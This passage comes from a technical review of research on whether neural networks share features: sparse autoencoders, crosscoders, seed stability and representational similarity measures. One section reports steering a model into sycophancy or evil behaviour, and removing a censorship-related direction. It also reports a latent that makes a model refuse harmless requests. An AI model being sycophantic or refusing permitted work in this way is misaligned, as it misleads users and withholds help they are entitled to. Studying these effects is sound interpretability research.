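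These results apply to a minority of latents that Lan and colleagues had already selected for being alike, and removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. They also used little text to pair the latents. For the Pythia models, they matched SAEs with 32,768 latents each using 30,000 tokens. A latent active on 0.02% of tokens, like the one for "pone", would be active only about six times in that sample.

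As a control, the researchers compared Pythia-70m with a copy that had random weights. Only about 1% of the pairs survived the filters, and their scores were very low. This suggests the similarity comes from what the models learned and not just from the text. The low survival rate is weaker evidence, because the researchers had to train new SAEs on much less data for this test, and only 2% to 4% of pairs survived in their other experiments with such SAEs.

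### The rotation problem

Neither measure penalises a rotation between two models. In the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) examined how large that rotation is by taking nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds and applying the SAE from one to the activations of the others. From the second block onwards, the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation.

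McCann then ran the models on the same text and calculated the rotation $R$ that brought one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. With that single correction, the same SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. The rotation itself looked random. The distance between a rotation and the identity matrix $I$, which leaves everything in place, satisfies

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

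where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is zero on average, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for a model with 512 dimensions. The measured average was 31.99, and the rotations' eigenvalues also fitted a random distribution.

Networks A and B from the animal example are also related by a rotation, and the stripes monitor had to be corrected for it. A steering vector, which is a direction researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, needs the same correction. The rotation is easy to calculate, but this requires running both models on the same text first.

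McCann presents this as a correction to earlier work that, according to the post, relied on the angles between SAE directions. That description does not fit the studies by Bricken and colleagues or Lan and colleagues, who paired latents by their activations. Rotating the model's space would not change those pairings.

The post's own evidence also has two problems. First, it reports that directions in different Pythia models have an average best cosine similarity above 0.9, but a random rotation in 512 dimensions would make matching directions nearly perpendicular. Both results could hold if the cosines were measured after alignment, though the post does not mention this. Second, explained variance is a weak test of shared features. When McCann replaced the activations with random vectors with the same mean and covariance, the explained variance was still 94% to 98%. The rotation might therefore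 succeed largely by aligning the two models' overall covariance.

### One dictionary for several models

Instead of matching separate SAEs, one can train a single dictionary for all the models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which can account for any rotation or difference in width, but the latents are shared, so latent 500 is the same in every model.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report in *SharedSAE* that researchers first built dictionaries of this kind for several models in vision and multimodal work. In the universal sparse autoencoder of Thasarathan and coauthors, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of inputs, and every model has its own decoder, which must reconstruct that model's activations from the result. A latent that is useful to only one model contributes little to this task, so training favours latents useful to all of them.

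Crosscoders allow more room for differences. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, designed them to follow features through the layers of a single model, but the same equations work for several models. If $a^m(x)$ is the activation vector of model $m$ on input $x$, then the latents and the reconstructions are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_e^m a^m(x) + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^m(x) = W_d^m f(x) + b_d^m.$$

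All the models contribute to a single set of latent activations, and each model has its own direction $d_i^m$ for latent $i$. Training minimises

$$\sum_m \|a^m(x) - \hat{a}^m(x)\|^2 + \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \|d_i^m\|.$$

The lengths of the directions, known as decoder norms, show how much each model depends on a latent. For two models, researchers usually calculate

$$r_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

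A value near 0.5 means both models have the latent, a value near 1 means only A has it, and a value near 0 means only B does.

The form of the penalty affects whether training favors shared latents. Suppose that a feature has a direction of length 1 in both models. If the penalty adds the two lengths, a shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of activation, the same as two separate latents. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared latent's penalty would be only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, and training would favor merging. Even when the lengths are added, limited dictionary space favors sharing, because a shared latent takes up one place in the crosscoder's dictionary instead of two.

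Ognev and colleagues extended sharing further with SharedSAE, which they trained on four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers cut the text into stretches that begin and end at the same place for all four. For each stretch, SharedSAE selects the 128 latents that will be active, half the time using all four models jointly and half the time using one model picked at random. Each model's decoder must then reconstruct that model's activations from its own latent activations and from those of every other model.

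When each model selected its latents independently, SharedSAE retained 96.6% of the explained variance of SAEs trained separately for each model. The median correlation of a latent's activations between models was 0.785, 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched after training. Of the 128 latents each model selected for a given token, an average of 59 were common to all four models.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, mapped activations from several models into a common space and then trained an ordinary SAE there. They measured agreement with the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. Each pair of models scored between 0.59 and 0.61, compared with about 0.001 by chance. Since 32 latents are active for each model, a score of 0.6 means the two models share 24 of them.

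Kim and colleagues trained the common space to place activations for the same text close together and activations for different texts further apart, so it did not have to exist beforehand. They also excluded models that looked incompatible at the start. They fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to Llama's and tested whether it could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for the others. The overlap of 0.6 is therefore an estimate for models that already align well.

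### Discovered or imposed?

Joint training rewards shared latents, so high overlap does not show that dictionaries trained separately on each model would be the same. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that SharedSAE's training directly promotes two of their three criteria for sharing: selection of the same latents across models and correlated activations in those latents. SPARC, a similar system, produced even more strongly correlated activations than SharedSAE when it selected latents jointly for the models, but much of that agreement disappeared when it selected them separately for each model.

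Their third criterion required a latent to mean the same thing in every model, which training did not directly encourage. The researchers wrote descriptions of the latents and tested how well each description distinguished text that activated the latent from other text. Only 17% of latents had a clear description in at least one model, but those descriptions usually worked for the other models too, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1.

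In another test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model released after the dictionary was trained. The shared dictionary explained slightly more of Hunyuan's variance than a separate SAE did. The new encoder did learn to imitate which features were active for the original models. But it consists of one linear map and a threshold, so it could hardly have succeeded unless Hunyuan already encoded much of the same information in an accessible form.

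In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tried something similar with a crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They began with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared latents closest to that direction in Llama, took a weighted average of the same latents' directions in Qwen, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. Directions for evil behaviour and hallucination also transferred.

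These tests make it unlikely that the shared dictionaries are mere artefacts of training. They show that one dictionary can describe several models almost as well as separate dictionaries can. But many dictionaries may describe a given model about equally well, and joint training selects one that fits all the models. Joint training therefore can't establish whether each model actually uses the features in the shared dictionary.

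Shared latents can have different effects in different models, which suggests some caution. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each latent influenced each model's output, and the scores had a correlation of just 0.48 between models. Adding the same latent's direction usually pushed every model towards the same concept, but the effects still partly differed. If the four models were a teacher and its students, a description of what a latent responds to would apply across them more reliably than a description of how it affects their output.

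### Features found in only one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken were mainly interested in the differences between models. An ordinary crosscoder finds these poorly because its training favours shared latents. Even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the average decoder norm ratio was 0.89, so Qwen still used them a little. Known artefacts can also make a shared feature look specific to one model.

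They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In their main experiment, 5% of the 131,072 latents could reconstruct only Llama's activations, another 5% only Qwen's, and the rest both. In tests on artificial data with known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. The researchers chose the 5% in advance, so it is not an estimate of how much the models differ.

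To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate the latent's direction from one to the other. They then added the direction to each model's activations, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similarly the models behaved. A latent received the maximum exclusivity score of 5 if the models behaved quite differently.

The most striking results concern politics and company policy:

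| Model | Exclusive latent | Effect of adding its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers on sensitive topics |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Assertions that the United States is superior |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Statements that it is ChatGPT |

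The last two come from a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, which also had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Subtracting the Qwen latent's direction had the opposite effect to adding it. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when the direction was subtracted. Across 30 prompts about China, the direction had a strong effect on Qwen and almost none on Llama.

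Jiralerspong and Bricken found these latents by looking for them, so the latents don't show that models agree on general concepts and differ mainly in their policies and values. They had Claude flag latents related to subjects such as censorship, bias and manipulation, then selected the ones with the clearest effects. Claude flagged 251 of about 5,100 interpretable latents exclusive to Qwen and 351 of about 4,100 exclusive to Llama. Most of the flagged latents were about violence, hacking, sexual content and other general safety topics. Many had close equivalents among the other model's exclusive latents, so the crosscoder had probably failed to pair them.

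Latents sampled at random from those with the maximum exclusivity score are even more ordinary. Those exclusive to Llama include hiking trails, severe winter weather and descriptions of database queries, while those exclusive to Qwen include leap years, marriage customs and the web framework Django. Both models presumably encode information about hiking and leap years. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that exclusivity applies to the representation, not the concept, since one model can use several directions to encode what another encodes in one. They also say that most exclusive latents do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

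The political latents are still better evidence of a real difference than the one for hiking trails, because they match differences in how the models behave. The researchers also found no exclusive latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Llama, and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen. The Chinese Communist Party latent appeared in all three training runs of the crosscoder with different seeds, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. So values and policies are among the things that differ between models, but there is no good evidence that they differ *more* than general concepts do. Testing that would require also counting the value-related latents in the shared part of the dictionary and comparing the proportions.

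## How much a feature match depends on the autoencoder

Wang and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model and found an average best correlation of only 0.81. Some of the mismatch between SAEs trained on different models therefore probably comes from the SAEs themselves. Researchers can measure how much by comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Their feature directions are directly comparable because they lie in the same activation space, with no rotation between them.

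### Two seeds, one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. They paired latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide.

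They ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions, which determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction, and once on the encoder directions, which determine what it responds to. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

On a middle layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

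Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

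The rate also depends on the training setup. It fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues used than for TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* strongest latents for each input and set the rest to zero.

*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider range using the same threshold on decoder directions alone. For SAEs trained on the Pile, a large text collection, the share was 58% on Llama 3.2 1B but 11% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% for SAEs trained on text the model had generated and 13% for those trained on an instruction dataset. These SAEs were trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, so short training may explain some of the low figures.

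Training SAEs from the same seed can inflate the match between them. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed, so matches within that collection may be partly due to the shared seed.

### Splitting and absorption

Two SAEs can also encode the same information but divide it differently. In feature splitting, a single latent in one SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one SAE for Gemma-2-2B has separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and tokens that begin with a capital "L".

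Suppose that one SAE has separate latents for lowercase and capital tokens, and another has one latent for both. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the activation similarity between a whole latent and one of its parts is the square root of that part's share of the squared activation. If lowercase tokens account for 80% of the squared activation, the similarities are √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for the lowercase latent and √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for the capital one. The capital latent would fail a threshold of 0.5, even though both SAEs encode capital letters. If a latent split into three equal parts, each would have a similarity of 0.58, and none would pass a threshold of 0.7.

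Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to any token starting with "S", but it was inactive on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. This latent was about five times as active as the general one usually was, so it contributed about as much of the letter's direction as the general one usually did. Removing it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

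The pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Every occurrence of "short" starts with "S", so an SAE can store both facts in one latent and avoid activating a second. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Another SAE for the same model might keep "short" separate and absorb the letter into "snake" instead. The two "starts with S" latents would be active on different sets of words. The two "short" latents would point in different directions, because only one would include the letter. If the directions for the word and the letter were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the "short" latents would be 1/√2, or 0.71, which is barely a match.

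Suvorikova and colleagues allow for such cases by replacing yes-or-no matches with fractions. They give each latent a mass in proportion to its average squared activation, and the masses in each dictionary add up to 1. They then look for the cheapest way to move all the mass from one dictionary to the other, a problem known as optimal transport. Moving a unit of mass from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

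$$c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk}),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is their activation similarity. An additional term in the calculation spreads the mass out slightly. A latent that has split can send part of its mass to each of its parts.

Two SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories each had a latent that responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the mass the second received. Almost half of the second latent therefore corresponds to something else, even though nearly all of the first corresponds to it. These fractions depend on the text and on the amount of spreading. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that they don't show that two latents have the same meaning or effect.

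### What recurs across seeds and datasets

Splitting and absorption suggest that some of the missing latents are present in another form. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

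About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, 76% to 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and they tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

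Although individual unstable latents did not recur, the subspace they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features each had their own direction and another 20 shared a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, and each SAE learns a different one. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable latents, but the experiment does not show that it accounts for all of those in GPT-2.

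Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a stronger case for a common set of features. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, which they call atoms. If the inputs are varied enough, this set is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes all the representations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs recover more of the atoms as they get larger, starting with the most common.

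The theory implies that SAEs trained on different data should share the atoms common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in an SAE trained on another dataset. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and typically 1%. But principal components are a weak baseline, since a small change in the data can rotate those with similar variance. A more demanding comparison would be the match rate between SAEs trained on the same dataset with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose's rates of 30% and 42% both fall between 26% and 59%, although they come from different models.

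About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Some broad latents, such as one for words beginning with "a", split in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones, as the theory predicts. The splitting disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest, so too tight a limit on active latents may have caused it.

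These results could be compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less, although the two seem to conflict. Under the theory, if the frequency of the atom with rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-2}$, the number of recovered atoms grows at least as fast as the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary four times as large might then have only twice as many reproducible latents, which would halve their share of the dictionary.

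### Tokens and massive activations

Some matches are weak evidence of what two models have in common. A latent that responds to a single word will match any other latent that responds to that word, because both are active on the same tokens. Such a match shows that both models received the word, but not that they use it in the same way.

Such latents can differ even within one model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs latents that respond to the same token from two families of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and counts the layers at which each latent was causally necessary. The two counts were within two layers of each other in 93% of cases for tokens from code and mathematics, but in only 29% for function words.

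A latent can have a convincing description without reappearing across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, presumably because even an untrained network passes on information about its input. But few of these latents reappeared across seeds.

Many language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, known as massive activations, which can also inflate the similarity between latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.85 with this direction and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine similarity with each other is 0.85², or about 0.72, which passes the usual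 threshold.

Few latents lean that far, so this probably adds only a few false matches to a dictionary. The effect on explained variance is much larger. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A dictionary borrowed from another model could therefore explain nearly all the variance while capturing little beyond that direction.

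The dominant direction can also hide agreement between SAEs. An SAE can rebuild it from many different sets of latents whose other components cancel out, and SAEs with different seeds use different sets. These latents look important because when one is removed, the others no longer cancel out. In five models, SAEs with different seeds shared only 5% to 11% of their 50 most important latents, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents.

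Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share among the top 50 rose to between 73% and 99.5%. The share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain little of the overall disagreement between seeds.

### Removing a latent and its match

Latents that match in direction might still have different effects when researchers edit a model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired latents across seeds by their decoder directions, then compared the effect of removing one latent from the model's activations with the effect of removing its match. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared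 size of the first effect.

| Model and layer | Latents in each SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

Li used the second setting to develop the test and the other three to evaluate it. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so the matches reflect more than chance. But at layer 11 of DINOv2, halving the dictionary size raised the match rate from 41% to 70%.

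In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 still failed. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but shuffled which inputs activated it. All 640 pairs failed, even though their decoder directions matched perfectly.

The arithmetic explains why a cosine of 0.7 is so weak here. At the edited layer, the error from removing the match instead of the original is

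$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the relative size of those activations. Removing nothing gives an error of 1. If the activations are equally large and both cosines are 0.7, the error is 1.02, so removing the match is slightly worse than doing nothing. For the error to be 0.25 or less, the product of the two cosines must be at least 0.875. A rule based on this error predicted the result of the full test correctly for about 99% of pairs.

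### False differences in crosscoders

Crosscoders need no pairing step, but their training can create apparent differences between models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, because their directions in the base model had almost no length.

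One cause is shrinkage. Suppose that a latent has a fixed activation $f$ and that the feature's true length in one model is $s$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, training chooses the length $d$ that minimises $(s-d)^2f^2 + \lambda f d$, which is

$$d = \max\left(0,\ s - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right).$$

If the penalty subtracts 0.2, a feature with length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while the same feature with length 0.15 in the base model disappears. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of the feature.

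The other cause is that this penalty is no lower for one shared latent than for two separate ones, so the crosscoder can represent a shared feature with a chat-only latent and use other latents to reconstruct it in the base model.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much each chat-only latent's direction had to be scaled to fit each model's activations, then divided the base model's scaling factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 latents had ratios too high to count as specific to the chat model.

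BatchTopK training largely fixes the problem. It keeps only the strongest latents across each batch of inputs, an average of 100 per input in this experiment, and doesn't penalize the lengths of directions. Weak directions therefore no longer shrink to zero, and training discourages duplicates because they take up places that other latents could use. The researchers then used decoder norms to rank the top 3,176 latents by how specific they looked to the chat model. Adding the more specific half to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions early in a response, while adding the other half closed only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the same ranking did not identify the important latents.

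Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and overestimate how much structure two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It suggests that the standard crosscoder objective causes this error when the two models' activations differ substantially. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested an earlier remedy, which reserves part of the dictionary for shared latents and lets them be active more often. This leaves the remaining latents freer to specialise in one model. However, the reserved latents must have identical directions in both models, so the method suits a model and its fine-tuned version better than two models related by a rotation.

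### A ceiling and a floor

A match rate between two models should therefore be compared with a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the match rate between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. The floor is the rate that chance and shared inputs would produce, for example between a trained network and an untrained one that process the same text. Random dictionaries give a weaker floor because they also remove the shared token statistics. All three rates should come from the same matching rule and from SAEs with the same size, sparsity and amount of training.

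Suppose the ceiling is 40%, the floor is 10%, and two models have a match rate of 28%. Subtracting the floor from both the match rate and the ceiling gives a shared fraction of (28 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 60%. Dividing 28 by 40 would give 70%, but the same method would give 25% for two models at the floor.

Even without a floor, dividing by the ceiling can give a badly wrong answer. For example, a dictionary might have 1,000 latents, of which 400 reappear with every seed and 600 never do, so the ceiling is 40%. If 280 of the 400 stable latents have a match in the other model, the match rate is 28%, and dividing by the ceiling gives 70%. But the 600 unstable latents would have no match even in another SAE for the same model, so the comparison can't show whether the other model has the features behind them. The true share of features in common could be anywhere from 28%, if the other model has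 none of those features, to 88%, if it has all of them. The 70% figure is correct only if stable and unstable latents are equally likely to correspond to shared features, which is doubtful, since unstable latents tend to activate less often and respond to narrower patterns.

It may also be unclear which ceiling to use when comparing two models. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the match rates between two seeds were 58% on the 1B Llama model and 11% on the 8B model. If those ceilings applied to a comparison between the two models, a match rate of 15% would be 26% of the first ceiling but higher than the second.

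It is safer to report all three rates and restrict the conclusion to latents that reappear across seeds. In the example, 70% of the stable latents have a counterpart in the other model. The other 600 require a different method, such as comparing the subspaces they span.

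## Similar geometry and the platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare two networks by checking whether both represent the same inputs as similar, which doesn't require matching neurons or latents. For example, if one network places a horse close to a zebra and far from a jellyfish, they check whether the other does too. This works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons, or if one processes photographs and the other processes captions. Most of the evidence that vision and language models resemble each other comes from comparisons like this.

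### Kernels and two ways to compare them

A kernel is a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The usual measure of similarity is the dot product of the two activation vectors, so the entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$. Network A from the animal example has this kernel:

| | Horse | Tiger | Zebra | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
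| Tiger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network B has the same kernel, because a rotation does not change dot products. In network C, where the stripes neuron is ten times as active, the entry for tiger and zebra is 100 instead of 1. Comparing two kernels means measuring "the similarity of similarities", as the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky put it in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

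Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only a small part of this information. For each of $n$ inputs, it lists the $k$ nearest other inputs in each model and calculates the share of the list that the models have in common. The score is the average over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\big|.$$

The score does not depend on the order of the neighbours within each list, their exact distances, or the arrangement of the inputs outside it. If the two models' lists were unrelated, the average score would be $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$ neighbours among $n = 1{,}024$ inputs.

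Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole kernel. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' activation matrices after subtracting the mean of each column. With $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In other words, CKA treats each table as one long vector and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two. It ignores rotations, reflections and the overall scale of the activations, but stretching a single direction can lower the score.

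*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced CKA as a way of comparing neural networks. CKA reliably identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds, while earlier measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps did not. Wider networks also learned more similar representations, an early sign that similarity might increase with scale.

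### The same neighbours at different distances

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that networks E, F and G each have a layer with a single neuron, so they place five animals along a line:

| Network | Lion | Tiger | Zebra | Horse | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 42 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 42 |

F squeezes the four land animals together, but every animal has the same nearest neighbour as in E. The order of all ten distances is the same too, so mKNN is 1 for any choice of $k$. With only one neuron, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two rows. Subtracting the means gives (−17, −16, 3, 4, 26) for E and (−10, −9, −7, −6, 32) for F, so

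$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1101^2}{1246 \times 1290} \approx 0.75.$$

G is the same as F except that the tiger and the zebra have swapped places. Four of the five animals now have a different nearest neighbour, so mKNN with $k = 1$ falls to 0.2. But the CKA between F and G is 0.99, because the distance to the jellyfish dominates both kernels.

CKA drops modestly between E and F, but it can drop much further. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that a distortion can preserve the order of all distances and still bring CKA close to zero if there are many inputs and they vary along only a few directions.

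### What the hypothesis claims

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that the representations of neural networks are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in their training objectives, data and modalities (types of data, such as text or images). The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Images and text are the shadows, and the world that produced them is outside the cave.

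The hypothesis claims that capable models become alike, and that they approach a statistical model of reality, meaning a representation of how likely different events are to occur together in the world. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, models trained on the same data might become alike because they all learn its quirks. Similarity between models trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and captions, is better evidence for the second claim because the data have fewer quirks in common.

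Huh and colleagues give one concrete version of the second claim. They imagine a world of discrete events in which every event has exactly one image and one description. In this world, certain training methods would make the similarity between two events equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This is zero if $a$ and $b$ occur together as often as they would by chance. If they occur together four times as often as that, it is log 4, or about 1.4.

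The researchers tested this on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 images and converted the resulting pointwise mutual information (PMI) into distances. They also measured the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. In both cases, the colours formed roughly the same layout as in a standard colour space designed to match human perception. This is suggestive, but the comparison is qualitative and covers only one small domain.

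Some philosophical critics accept that models are becoming alike but reject the claim that they are converging toward a representation of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. This objection is partly about wording, since a model could still represent the distribution.

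*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more difficult objection, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on a dark night, we need an explanation of why it represents horses and not "horses or cows in the dark". Correlations alone cannot provide one. Networks A and D have the same kernel for the four animal photographs, even though one encodes hooves and the other grass.

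### 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by calculating mKNN ($k = 10$) between pairs of models on 1,000 images from Places-365. They also tested the models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which range from natural photographs to specialised images. They counted a model as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance.

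They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the alignment within each group. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

However, the models also differed in other ways. Sixty were fairly small convolutional networks trained on a wide range of datasets, some synthetic. Another 17, including the largest models, were vision transformers. If the most capable group was mainly vision transformers trained on natural photographs, their similar architecture and data could explain some of the agreement.

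### Images and their captions

A second experiment compared vision models, which processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, with language models, which processed the images' captions. If two images were neighbours in a vision model, their captions should also be neighbours in a language model.

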